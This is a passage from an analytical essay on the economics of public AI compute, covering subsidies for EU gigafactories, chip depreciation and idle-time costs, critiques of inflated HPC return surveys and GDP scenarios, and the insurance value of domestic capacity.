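Public money can also displace other public money, and Ramey found signs of this in the 2009 highway grants. The same could happen with compute if a university cancels its own cluster when a national machine opens. The university could instead spend more on staff to prepare data and adapt software for the national machine, and an evaluator should count that extra spending as a cost.

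Public compute competes with private investment more directly than highways did. Hardly any company would have built a rival interstate, and trucks need roads, so public and private capital mostly complemented each other. A public chip, however, can do the same calculations as a private one. Public compute is therefore more likely to crowd in spending on things that work with chips, such as data, software and skilled staff, than spending on more chips. It can still lead to more private chips when a public customer's business makes a private data centre possible.

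### A public customer for the gigafactories

The EU's plan for AI gigafactories relies on this exception, since much of the public money will buy computing time. A long government contract can help a consortium borrow, because lenders know that part of its income is safe.

Suppose a site costs €4 billion and its equipment lasts five years. If lenders and shareholders require a return of 12% a year, the site has to earn €1.11 billion a year after running costs. If a public contract for a third of the computing time persuades them to accept 9%, it has to earn only €1.03 billion. A site that expects to earn €1.07 billion would then be built only with the contract. One that expects €1.2 billion would be built anyway, and one that expects €0.9 billion would not be built in either case. A higher price for the computing time would bring in more sites, but whatever the government pays above the market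 price is a subsidy.

The planned €30 billion includes €10 billion of public money, which implies €2 of private money for every public euro. How much of the private money is additional depends on what investors would otherwise have spent on similar capacity.

| Private investment without the scheme | Private investment with it | Additional private money per public euro |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €20bn | €2.00 |
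| €15bn | €20bn | €0.50 |
| €20bn | €20bn | €0 |
| €25bn | €20bn | −€0.50 |

The outcome in the last row is possible if companies postpone their own projects to compete for public contracts, or if a gigafactory takes grid capacity that another data centre would have used. Even the total of €30 billion may count some chips twice. If private investors buy the chips and public bodies then pay to use them, only the purchase is investment in new capacity.

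A subsidy covering a third of the cost is probably enough to change some decisions. The Carnegie Endowment warned that subsidies rarely change a project's economics much, but it was referring to smaller subsidies. The lack of bids by the original deadline also suggests that investors did not see the scheme as free money for sites they were about to build. But companies may have been planning similar sites without public money and its conditions, or waiting for better terms. The Nordic-Baltic consortium has announced a bid, which is not yet an investment, and the announcement does not show what its members would have built without the subsidy.

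A search found no estimates of how much additional private investment the gigafactories or the IndiaAI Mission had caused. For the gigafactories, it is too early to tell. The most useful evidence will come from existing records of applications for grid connections and planning permission. If a winning consortium had applied for either on the same site before the call opened in July 2026, at least part of the project would probably have been built anyway. The EU should also track the losing consortia, because any that build without public money will show how much the winners might have built without it.

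## Short lifetimes, delays and idle machines

A government that knows how much extra computing its money will buy still has to consider how long that computing will last. A road may lose 2% of its value in a year, while an AI accelerator (a GPU or another chip built for AI) may lose 25%. The same annual return can therefore be enough to justify building a road but too low to justify buying accelerators.

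### What an asset has to earn in a year

An investor with £100 could lend it at a real interest rate of 3% and have £103 a year later. If the investor buys chips instead, they bring in a year's income, and the investor can then sell them. Chips that have lost 25% of their value sell for £75, so the income has to be at least £28 to match the £103. In general, an asset breaks even when

R + (1 − d) = 1 + i, or R = i + d

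R is the gross return, i is the real interest rate, and d is economic depreciation. The gross return is the year's income after electricity and staff costs, divided by the asset's value at the start of the year. The condition also applies to a government that never sells its machines, because a machine's remaining value depends on the work it can still do.

The rates in this table are round-number assumptions.

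| Asset | Real interest rate | Depreciation | Gross return needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Buildings and power supply | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Accelerators | 3% | 25% | 28% |
| AI site: two-thirds computing equipment, one-third buildings and power | 3% | about 18% | about 21% |

The 2014 meta-analysis of public capital implied a return of about 22 cents a year on each dollar. After interest and depreciation, a road with that return would net 17 cents, an AI site would net about one cent, and the chips alone would lose six cents.

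The hypothetical £100 million machine loses £20 million of its value each year, so it has to earn £23 million in its first year. It earns £40 million, but only because its additionality is 40%. At 20%, it would add £20 million a year and lose money, while a road with the same cost and benefits would be an excellent investment.

Forecasts for roads and chips are also sensitive to different inputs. Raising the interest rate from 3% to 6% increases what a road must earn by 60%, from 5% to 8%, but increases what chips must earn by only 11%. For chips, the depreciation rate matters far more than the interest rate. A government that wants to keep £1 billion worth of chips in service must spend about £250 million a year on replacements, compared with £20 million for roads of the same value. An announcement that gives only the purchase price omits this annual spending.

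### What a site consists of

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. A 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data centre itself and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. In its first year, the one-gigawatt campus would have to earn about $8.6 billion after running costs, or 21% of what it cost to build, and more than $7 billion of that would only make up for its loss in value.

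The research group Epoch AI uses a slightly different method for its estimates of data centre costs. It assumes a lifespan for each type of equipment and works out the fixed annual payment that would repay the price with interest over that time. At a real interest rate of 3%, equipment that lasts n years needs a payment of

0.03 ÷ (1 − 1.03^−n)

for each £1 of its price. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, assume in one calculation that computing equipment lasts four years and buildings, power and cooling systems fifteen. Those lifespans give 27% for the equipment and 8% for the rest, or 21% for the whole site, the same as before. They also cite an investment firm's estimate that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. At three years the site needs 26%, and at six years 15%.

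Because buildings and grid connections last longer than chips, a government can replace worn-out or obsolete equipment without paying for the whole site again. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a second set of equipment would cost about a third less than a new site. A grid connection may also become more valuable if new applicants face long queues.

A building designed for one generation of chips may not suit the next. Older server racks drew 5 to 10 kilowatts each, while current AI racks can draw well over 100 and often need liquid cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh's account of the financing of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre shows how wary investors are. Lenders wanted to be sure of their money until 2049, but Meta wanted the freedom to leave. It agreed to five successive four-year leases and promised that if it left early and the owners had to sell, it would cover any shortfall below a guaranteed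 minimum value. A government that co-finances a site should find out who bears the risk of such a shortfall.

### How quickly chips lose value

Many technology companies spread the cost of their accelerators over five or six years. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), investors have publicly disputed whether the chips last that long.

Resale prices suggest that 25% a year is a reasonable assumption, and perhaps a low one. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives second-hand prices for two older Nvidia chips. The A100 cost $12,000 when it came out in May 2020 and $1,900 in March 2026, an average loss of 27% a year. The V100's price fell from $10,000 in May 2018 to $60, or 48% a year. The paper also lists a used H100, the chip that followed the A100, at $18,500, compared with about $32,000 new in 2024, a loss of roughly a quarter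 a year. Prices fell faster as the chips got older, though the paper has no resale prices for about the first three years.

A chip with a low resale price can still work. Cao and colleagues built a cluster from 128 used V100s and other second-hand parts and ran it for a year. The cluster could run a 70-billion-parameter language model, but used so much electricity that it made financial sense only where power was cheap. Chips usually lose value long before they wear out, because newer ones do the same work for less money.

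Older chips have recently earned more than sceptics expected. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that resale prices did not justify lifespans of five or six years. It predicted that once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became plentiful, running H100s in data centres short of power would make no sense at any rent. Yet one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By September, the hourly rate without a long contract was $3.28, the Korean journalist 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). In late November, H100 rents were still up nearly 60% on the year, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which also mentions tighter credit as a possible cause.

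Companies that could not get enough new chips rented old ones. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives another reason to rent old chips, which can cheaply run open-weight models (AI models that anyone can download). Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has a commercial interest in this market, but its explanation is plausible.

At these rents, chips could earn far more than 28% a year. A one-year H100 contract in March 2026 brought in about $20,600, more than the price of a used chip. Even after paying for a server, a building and electricity, the owner earned a very high return. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimated, with a considerable margin of error, that a new data centre would pay for itself in about a year at the on-demand rents of October 2025.

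Such returns are unlikely to last, because they encourage companies to build more data centres. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Multi-year rents for some of the newest chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The causes included a new American export order, which left more chips on the domestic market, and more expensive financing and construction bottlenecks, which reduced demand. However, Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used to train AI models were still rising. A forecaster who assumed that rents charged during a shortage would continue for five years could greatly overstate the return.

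High rental prices also make it more expensive to give computing time away. If a government could rent out an hour on its machine for $3.28, it should give that hour to a researcher only if the project's benefits to society are worth at least that much, even if the hour costs the government much less to provide.

AI models can lose value even faster than the chips used to train them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that developers announce a model's retirement after a median of eleven months, when its share has fallen to a fortieth of its peak, and stop offering it after sixteen. If a country trains a national language model on its cluster, a forecast should not assume that the first version will bring benefits for ten years. Published discoveries made with the cluster can stay useful much longer.

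### Waiting to switch on

Ramey simulated how delays affect public investment in general. In one simulation, the government spends the money over six quarters and the new assets become productive only at the end. In her model of an economy with idle workers, this delay reduces the first-year multiplier from 1.12 to 0.08, so the investment provides almost no stimulus when a recession might call for it. Such delays are normal. The American stimulus programme of February 2009 favoured projects that were ready to start, yet only just over half of its federal highway money had gone out by June 2010.

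The delay lowers the long-run multiplier only from 1.8 to 1.7. Public capital in Ramey's model loses value slowly, so it provides nearly all the same benefits, just later. The same would be true of an AI site if the government bought the chips last. The government might also get more computing for its money, because newer chips would be available by then.

The result is very different if the government already owns the chips. With the rates assumed above, a finished road that stays closed for eighteen months loses about 7% of the discounted value of its lifetime benefits. Chips that sit in a warehouse for as long lose 38%, because they become obsolete whether or not anyone uses them.

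Van Nieuwerburgh's figures suggest that a 100-megawatt site would cost roughly $4.1 billion, including $2.8 billion for computing equipment. The table shows how much the government would lose in interest and depreciation if the site stood idle for a year, at the rates assumed earlier.

| What the government has already paid for | Cost of one idle year |
|---|---|
| Buildings and power supply, $1.3bn | $78m |
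| Buildings, power supply and computing equipment, $4.1bn | $862m |

For the Carnegie study, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a commercial 100-megawatt American site that would be worth about $10 billion to its owner over its lifetime. They estimate that a one-year delay would reduce that value by $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by $441 million and losing typical state tax breaks by $338 million.

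The site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, but a year's delay costs only $543 million because the owner still collects most of the income later. The loss is about the same as that from postponing $10 billion by a year at an interest rate of just under 6%, so it seems to include little of the cost of idle chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, but warn that this could change if operators sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates.

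Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, reached a similar conclusion about speed by comparing ways to power sites across the United States. Solar panels and batteries connected by direct current were rarely the cheapest source of energy, but they were quick to build. When the researchers counted the value of computing lost while waiting for power, this option became the cheapest in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas power could be delivered faster.

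These estimates measure commercial value and cost, not the return to a country. A public research machine earns no rent, and the loss from delaying it is the value of the postponed research. The Carnegie model's results also depend heavily on demand. A 5% rise in revenue increases the site's value by 8.5%. If that relationship holds for larger changes, a 30% fall in revenue would halve the value, a far greater loss than a year's delay would cause.

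Still, forecasters should use realistic dates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large site takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning and the year or so needed to reach full capacity. If a British agency bought chips on the day of approval, they would lose more than half their value before anyone used them.

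The EU's gigafactories have been delayed at an early stage, when delay matters less. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took delivery of its first chips. By December the Texas site was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the EU issued its call for tenders only in July 2026. Europe has waited longer for any benefits, but it has not paid for chips that are losing value in storage.

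### Money spent and computing done

Revenue from the hours when a machine is in use also has to cover its whole annual cost. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus would hold about 84,000 chips, and each chip with its share of the site would cost about $97,000. If the annual cost is 21% of that, each chip must bring in about $20,400 a year.

| Share of hours in use | Return needed per hour used, after running costs |
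|---|---|
| 100% | $2.33 |
| 70% | $3.33 |
| 35% | $6.66 |

In September 2026 anyone could rent a B200, a slightly older Nvidia chip, for $6.75 an hour, according to 정. At that price, a government whose machine was busy only 35% of the time would have paid about as much per useful hour as a renter, even before electricity and staff costs. A renter can also stop paying when there is no work to do.

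Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a commercial site is in use 70% of the time. A public machine could be in use more often, because researchers queue for free computing time, or less often, if they are awarded more hours than they are ready to use. Forecasters should get the actual figure from the machine's scheduling records and check what it measures. An agency can allocate every hour to a project even though many hours go unused, and badly written software can keep a chip busy all day while using a fraction of its capacity.

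In 2000, the economist Lant Pritchett argued more broadly that the money a government invests is not the same as the capital it creates. Most estimates of the public capital stock, including Munnell's for American states, add up past spending and subtract depreciation, which is accurate only if each pound spent creates a pound's worth of capital. A company that keeps overpaying for equipment or building things nobody needs will eventually go bankrupt, but a government can keep doing so for decades.

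Pritchett's argument implies that low estimated returns on recorded public capital in the infrastructure debate could mean either that roads do little for output, or that good roads are very productive but much of the money never became good roads. The first explanation would be a reason to build less, and the second a reason to improve how the government chooses and manages projects.

If only 60p of each pound becomes usable capital, a £100 million budget produces £60 million worth of chips. To recover the full £100 million, those chips would have to earn 47% a year on their actual value, instead of 28%. Waste on this scale should be easier to spot when a government buys chips than when it builds roads, because chips are standard products with a world price. But a government can pay the right price and still lose a quarter of the chips' value by leaving them in storage for a year, or get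 little from them because it hasn't hired people to run them.

Singh and Sengupta include such differences in their model of a government's AI budget. They measure computing capacity on a scale from 0 to 1, as

C = 1 − e^(−a·x)

where x is spending and a reflects the quality of institutions, suppliers and management. If a is half as large, the government has to spend twice as much to reach the same capacity. The formula is an assumption and not an estimate from data, but it makes clear that a forecaster cannot simply apply one country's results per pound to another.

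### Cheap electricity and compute exports

Some countries with cheap energy hope to sell computing to the rest of the world. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin, 2026), tests this idea with a trade model of 85 countries. Hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost of computing and costs much the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries.

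Financing costs can easily outweigh such a small advantage. Lokshin compares large cloud companies in rich countries with local operators in developing countries whose cost of capital is ten percentage points higher. The difference adds about $0.29 to the cost of each GPU hour, roughly four times the gap in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Under the break-even condition, if the interest rate rises from 3% to 13%, accelerators have to earn 38% a year instead of 28%. A government could lend to operators at lower rates, but taxpayers would then bear the risk that the chips lose value faster than expected.

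Buyers also care about where their data goes and whether the rules might change. In Lokshin's model, distrust among buyers in rich countries eliminates nearly all the export potential of low-cost developing countries. Actual investment fits this. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer of the 85 countries but has only 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract far more, although their costs are about average.

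A country with spare power can compete on speed as well as cost. When computing is scarce, it may be able to charge more because it can open a site sooner than its competitors. Speed is a better basis for an export plan than cheap electricity, but it is risky because the shortage could end before the site opens. A government that expects to export compute should check whether the plan would still break even if rents were 30% or 40% lower, and look for customers willing to sign long contracts before it orders the chips.

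## Claims built from success stories and GDP scenarios

Many of the largest claims about returns don't account for what a machine costs, how long it lasts or whether its users would have rented chips anyway. Some come from surveys of successful computing projects. Others present a forecast of what AI will add to GDP alongside a plan to buy compute.

### Sixty-seven success stories

The best-known survey figures come from IDC, a market research company that had a $410,000 grant from the US Department of Energy. *Creating Economic Models Showing the Relationship Between Investments in HPC* (Joseph, Conway and Dekate, 2013) collected 208 examples of what organisations had achieved with high-performance computing (HPC), meaning supercomputers and large clusters. Of these, 67 had financial results. On average, each dollar invested in HPC was associated with $356.5 of revenue and $38.7 of profit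 or cost savings, and the returns began after about two years.

The examples behind the averages differ greatly. Four from transport averaged $1,793 of revenue per dollar, while thirteen from manufacturing averaged $28. IDC also left out two extreme cases, one of them a finance company with $10,057 of revenue per dollar. Including that company would have raised the overall average from $356.5 to $536.2. A change that large implies that IDC had revenue figures for about 53 examples and weighted them equally, regardless of size.

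Giving each project's return equal weight can inflate the average. Suppose a £1 million computer leads to £300 million of revenue and a £100 million computer leads to £400 million. The average of the two ratios is £152 for every £1 spent, but the combined revenue is about £7 for every £1 spent.

Only four of the 67 examples came from government, and they averaged $3.9 of profit or savings per dollar, a tenth of the headline figure. They accounted for $175 million of the $379 million invested across all the organisations. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they are the closest in the survey to a government buying a computer for its own work.

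Joseph and colleagues warned readers to be very careful about using the data for important decisions, and wrote that showing cause and effect would take more research. But their proposal to the department had promised to show how more federal investment in HPC could improve the nation's economic success, so they had decided that the answer would be positive before they collected any data. They also recommended using their list of "success stories" to explain the importance of HPC to funding bodies.

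### From £300 to £1

Such a survey can produce a huge ratio from an ordinary investment. For example, a hypothetical company might spend £1 million on computing to design a new pump that brings in £300 million.

| What is left after each correction | Amount | Per £1 of computing |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue from the pump | £300m | £300 |
| After subtracting £200m of materials and services from other firms | £100m | £100 |
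| After subtracting £90m for staff and other equipment, which could have earned as much elsewhere | £10m | £10 |
| After subtracting the £8m that the company would have made by designing the pump on rented computers | £2m | £2 |
| After including another project that spent £1m on computing and failed | £2m | £1 |

IDC treated revenue as a measure of GDP, but GDP counts only value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. The steel in a pump, for example, is already part of the steelmaker's output. IDC's profit figure avoids this error and is therefore much more informative, but it shares the revenue figure's other faults.

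One problem is that the computer gets the credit for the whole project. Computing is often a small part of a project's cost, so dividing all the gains by the cost of computing gives a high ratio. A survey that asked the same companies about their electricity or their patent lawyers could find similar returns, and adding these returns together would count the same profit many times. One of IDC's main examples is the online payments company PayPal, which it estimated had saved about $700 million by using HPC to detect fraud as it happened. Cheaper computers or older methods would presumably have caught some of that fraud, and only the rest is a return on HPC.

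IDC asked for examples of returns, so projects that produced none are missing from its data. As with publication bias, the results that are easiest to find are unusually good. Without a list of all the projects that used HPC, nobody can work out how much the successes overstate the average return.

The figures also came from the organisations themselves. IDC often went back to them for more accurate data, and let those that could not give an exact sum choose a range. But the people who ran a project may overestimate in good faith how much a computer helped, and many of them want a bigger one, which could give them a reason to overstate the benefit.

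IDC's team later made one serious attempt to check for exaggeration. It asked outside experts to rate projects without seeing the project leaders' ratings, and the two sets of ratings mostly agreed. However, the experts rated how important each project was and how widely its results had spread. They did not audit its revenue or estimate what would have happened without the computer. Most of them also sat on the steering committee of an HPC users' association.

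### How the figures spread

The Department of Energy paid for a three-year follow-up, during which IDC's HPC team became a separate company, Hyperion Research. *To Create Full-Scale Predictive Economic Models on ROI and Innovation* (Joseph, 2017) reported results from more than 700 projects. The average was now $551 of revenue and $52 of profit per dollar. The team had planned to spend the last year separating the effect of HPC from the other causes of a project's success. It never did, because it had rejected more than half of its examples as untrustworthy and had too few left.

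A larger sample reduces only the errors that come from chance. Joseph found it reassuring that the averages had not changed dramatically as the sample grew, but if every example leaves out the counterfactual, an average of 700 will be more precise and still wrong. To find more cases, the team had also encouraged the directors of HPC centres to push their researchers to take part, and directors have little reason to push researchers whose projects failed.

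| Version | Revenue per $1 | Profit or savings per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2013 | $356.5 | $38.7 |
| IDC, 2013, with the extreme cases included | $536.2 | $65.5 |
| Hyperion, 2017 | $551 | $52 |
| Hyperion, as Dell used it in 2023 | $507 | $47 |

The organisations that repeated these figures mostly had an interest in more spending on HPC. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a public centre in Illinois, worked with Hyperion on a study of how such centres can attract industrial partners. AIwire's *Best Practices for HPC Centers and Their Industrial Partners* supported the case for these partnerships with the claim that every dollar invested in an HPC project "returns" $551 in revenue. Dell, then the second-largest supplier of HPC servers, sponsored an insideHPC article, *Dell*, that used the $507 and $47 figures to argue that the American government should invest more. Supercomputing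 centres in Germany and Japan hired Hyperion to study their users. A later evaluation of a British supercomputer used another IDC ratio, 30:1.

A rough calculation like those Gramlich and Aaron made for roads would have raised doubts. Hyperion expected industrial users around the world to buy nearly $9 billion worth of HPC in 2021. At $551 of revenue and $52 of profit per dollar spent, that single year's purchases would bring in about $5 trillion of revenue, equal to about a fifth of American GDP, and about $470 billion of profit. If the next dollar spent on HPC really earned $52 of profit, companies would have bought far more than $9 billion worth.

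Hyperion Research (2025) later studied the "ROI" (return on investment) from AI in scientific and engineering computing and found that 75.8% of sites felt their AI projects had met or exceeded expectations. This figure measures satisfaction, and a project can meet modest expectations and still lose money.

The surveys are still useful as evidence of what is possible. They show that a modest amount of computing sometimes contributes to a very valuable product, that returns vary hugely between projects, and that returns often take about two years to begin. An evaluator could also pick a few of the cases for closer study.

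### Where £47 billion a year came from

To build a top-down scenario, a forecaster estimates the share of work across the whole economy that AI could help with, multiplies it by the productivity gain in that work, and allows for how many firms will adopt AI. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, gives the ranges that researchers have found. AI could help with 23% to 80% of tasks and raise productivity in those tasks by 15% to 55%. Multiplying the low figures gives a gain of about 3.5%, and multiplying the high ones gives 44%. Published estimates of the gain over a decade range from less than 1% to 35%.

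British ministers used such a scenario in January 2025 to launch the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) says that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it, which could be worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. The productivity figure came from the IMF, not from the technology investor Matt Clifford, whom the government had commissioned to write the plan.

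The 1.5 points were the top of a range. Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) reported that in April 2024 the IMF expected AI to raise British productivity by 0.9% to 1.5% a year, compared with 0.1% to 0.8% worldwide. The IMF's annual review of the British economy that July, *United Kingdom 2024 Article IV Consultation* (2024), listed AI adoption only as something that could raise growth above its forecast.

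The government's announcement did not show how it calculated the £47 billion, but the figure is 1.5% of about £3.1 trillion, slightly more than British GDP at the time. It therefore seems to be the output that AI would add each year on top of its gains from earlier years. After ten such years, output would be 16% higher, which matches the IMF's upper estimate for the long run, and the gain would be about £500 billion a year. Treating £47 billion as the total annual gain would greatly understate what the scenario assumes.

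The IMF's own staff now use much lower figures. Bellon and colleagues put Britain's gain at 0.1% to 0.5% a year, still clearly above the European average. By the same calculation, that would add £3 billion to £16 billion a year instead of £47 billion.

None of these sums is a return on compute, and ministers did not claim otherwise, though they came close. They promised to increase public compute twentyfold to provide the processing power needed "to fully embrace this new technology", which repeats the condition attached to the £47 billion. But the expansion was only one of the plan's 50 recommendations, and much of the gain would depend on firms that never use public compute. Dividing the £47 billion by the expansion's cost of about £1 billion, which gives £47 a year for every £1, therefore does not measure the return on compute.

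Companies that sell computing use the same method. Google commissioned the consultancy Public First to estimate what AI could do for Asia and the Pacific, and Murphy (2025), in *The AI Opportunity in Asia Pacific*, put the gain at at least $2.5 trillion. A Google policy sheet presents the region's potential growth from AI alongside a call to invest in cloud services and compute.

### The same method, used against ownership

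A scenario can just as easily produce a large number that counts against national compute. Oxford Economics' *The economics of sovereign AI* (2026) examines what governments in Asia and the Pacific would gain or lose by insisting on domestic control of AI. The consultancy wrote the report for the AI Adoption Initiative, which Computer Weekly's *Strict sovereign AI policies could cost APAC economies billions* describes as a global community of AI policy experts.

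According to its technical appendix, the consultancy first divided the world's AI computing equipment in 2024 among countries by the size of their economies and how many of their firms used AI. It treated each country's share as its current need and assumed that need would grow with adoption. It then estimated the cost of the equipment, software and skilled developers that a country would need at home under different rules. To estimate how much the rules would slow adoption, it used indices of digital openness and limits on foreign ownership, along with construction delays. Finally, it converted slower adoption into lower productivity and GDP.

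One comparison covered five policies. The strictest requires a country to own everything from the chips to the applications, while the most open lets foreign suppliers compete if they meet certain standards. Mohanty's *Why full AI self-sufficiency would hold Asia Pacific back* gives the results for the strictest policy.

| Country | Extra direct cost, 2025–2035 | Share of GDP | GDP lost through slower adoption by 2035 |
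|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $149.7bn | 0.3% | $58.2bn |
| India | $102.5bn | 0.2% | $54.7bn |
| Singapore | $29.1bn | 0.4% | not given |

The estimated loss of GDP depends on an assumption that strict rules would delay adoption by three to five years and leave it permanently lower. The British announcement encouraged the opposite assumption, that national compute would help firms adopt AI. A forecaster can use either assumption to produce an estimate in the billions. Deciding between them would require measuring how ownership affects adoption.

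Most of the harm in Oxford Economics' strictest scenario comes from forcing firms to give up foreign suppliers, so the result is not an argument against every public machine. A government could build a supercomputer for researchers and let everyone else keep using American cloud services, which would avoid that harm. Mohanty accepts that targeted investment at home can make a country more resilient and build up its skills.

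### Using AI without owning the machines

The benefit of using AI is different from the benefit of owning AI compute, because a country can use machines located abroad. In mid-2025, 34% of British firms used AI, compared with 36% in the United States and 37% in the EU, according to Bellon and colleagues. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI. If firms needed domestic chips to use AI, Europe would be unlikely to have kept up with America. Adoption surveys are crude, however, and may count a firm that uses a chatbot once a week the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

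Suppose that in an invented country with a GDP of £1 trillion, AI would raise output by 6% if every firm used it. Half of them do, so the country gains £30 billion a year. Now the government spends £1 billion on compute, and the share of firms using AI rises from 50% to 50.1%. The extra output is

0.001 × 0.06 × £1 trillion = £60 million a year

or 6% of what the government spent. This is the return that belongs in a forecast. An AI site has to earn about 21% a year before depreciation to break even, so the purchase would lose money unless it raised adoption by at least 0.35 percentage points or brought other benefits. An analyst who credited the compute with the whole £30 billion would report £30 a year for every £1.

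Ownership can affect the return in ways other than adoption. Researchers may get time on large machines that they could not afford to rent. A hospital may be able to analyse records it cannot legally send abroad. Profits that would have gone to foreign cloud companies may stay at home. Each is a legitimate part of the return, and an evaluator can estimate each separately.

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, has given governments examples of such benefits. *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that AI agents at the French finance ministry cut document searches from two days to two minutes and saved €2 million across 10,000 employees. The saving of €200 per employee is believable, but nearly all of it comes from using AI rather than from running it on French machines. Measuring the benefit of the French machines would require comparing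 this system with the same software on rented computers, and Nvidia's example includes no such comparison.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made a more ambitious case for ownership in his foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025). He argued that some countries would make AI breakthroughs and export them, while others would have to buy them. Exporters earn profits that importers do not, and a successful AI company could be worth far more to Britain than the machines it trained on. But such a company needs more than compute, and the benefit is only what its staff and investors earn beyond what they would have earned otherwise. Importers also keep most of the productivity gains from the AI they buy, as they did with earlier technologies. Bellon and colleagues point out that the gains from computers and the internet came mainly from the industries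 that used them.

The comparison of countries also suggests that Britain has more pressing constraints than compute. Skills explained more of the difference in adoption rates than infrastructure or openness to trade did, although this correlation does not prove that skills were the cause. In the model of the British economy, training more people in AI and halving regulatory constraints would together raise the gains from AI by two-thirds.

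### When old evidence is a poor guide

Defenders of large investments reply that all this evidence is about earlier technology. IDC studied computers that simulated engines and weather. By late 2026, AI systems had proved major mathematical theorems and could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Studies of firms in 2023 could not have measured the value of such systems, which did not yet exist.

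This is a strong argument. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how quickly old results go out of date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested AI models on a simulated attack on a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. An economist estimating the value of AI for such work at the start of that period would have put it near zero. Bellon and colleagues, who finished their paper in June 2026, also acknowledge that current estimates of AI's effect may be too low, since AI could speed up innovation.

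Better AI can raise the return on state compute as well as the gains from AI in general. If AI became ten times as valuable in the invented country and the machine still raised adoption by 0.1 percentage points, the £60 million a year would become £600 million, and the government would earn back its money in less than two years. Researchers with no other access to large machines could gain even more, because the same chips can do much more useful work when they run better models.

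However, the more valuable AI becomes, the more firms will be willing to pay for it themselves. A company that hesitates to spend £10,000 on AI that saves £11,000 will not hesitate if it saves £110,000. The public machine might then have no effect on adoption. Chip rents would probably rise too, so the state would give up more by letting people use its machines for free. Progress in AI is therefore a good reason to expect higher returns where access to chips is rationed, but a much weaker one where users could rent them elsewhere.

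If the past is a poor guide, that doesn't support any particular number either. A forecaster should widen the range of possible returns in both directions, because an AI model that needs far less computing could also make a large machine unnecessary. Since chips lose about a quarter of their value each year, an unsure government has good reason to buy in stages. It can secure a building and a grid connection now, buy some of the chips, and decide on the rest after seeing what the first users achieve.

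### Insurance against losing access

The defenders also argue that a country that uses foreign AI depends on foreign governments for access. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses that had built them into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. International access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July.

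Protection against such an event has an economic value even in years when nothing goes wrong, just as fire insurance does. Bellon and colleagues find that even moderate disruptions to foreign models could cause large losses of output in Britain, and that investment in domestic AI therefore has substantial insurance value. A forecaster can estimate this value as

chance of a disruption each year × loss if it happens × share of the loss that domestic capacity prevents

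Suppose the invented country, which gains £30 billion a year from AI, has a 5% chance each year of losing foreign AI for three months. The loss would be £7.5 billion. If the government's £1 billion worth of compute could prevent a tenth of it, the insurance is worth

0.05 × £7.5 billion × 0.1 = £37.5 million a year

or 3.75% of the value of the compute. That is too little to justify the purchase alone, but it is a useful addition to other benefits. The value would be much higher if a sudden loss of AI brought hospitals or banks to a halt, or if the risk were 20% a year. It would be lower if firms could switch to another foreign supplier within days.

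The share of the loss that compute can prevent depends on which models the country can run. A national supercomputer would not have given anyone access to Mythos or Fable, because Anthropic keeps them on computers it controls. It could have run open-weight models, which are useful but still behind the best closed ones. In a joint British and American test of attacks on a simulated company network, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

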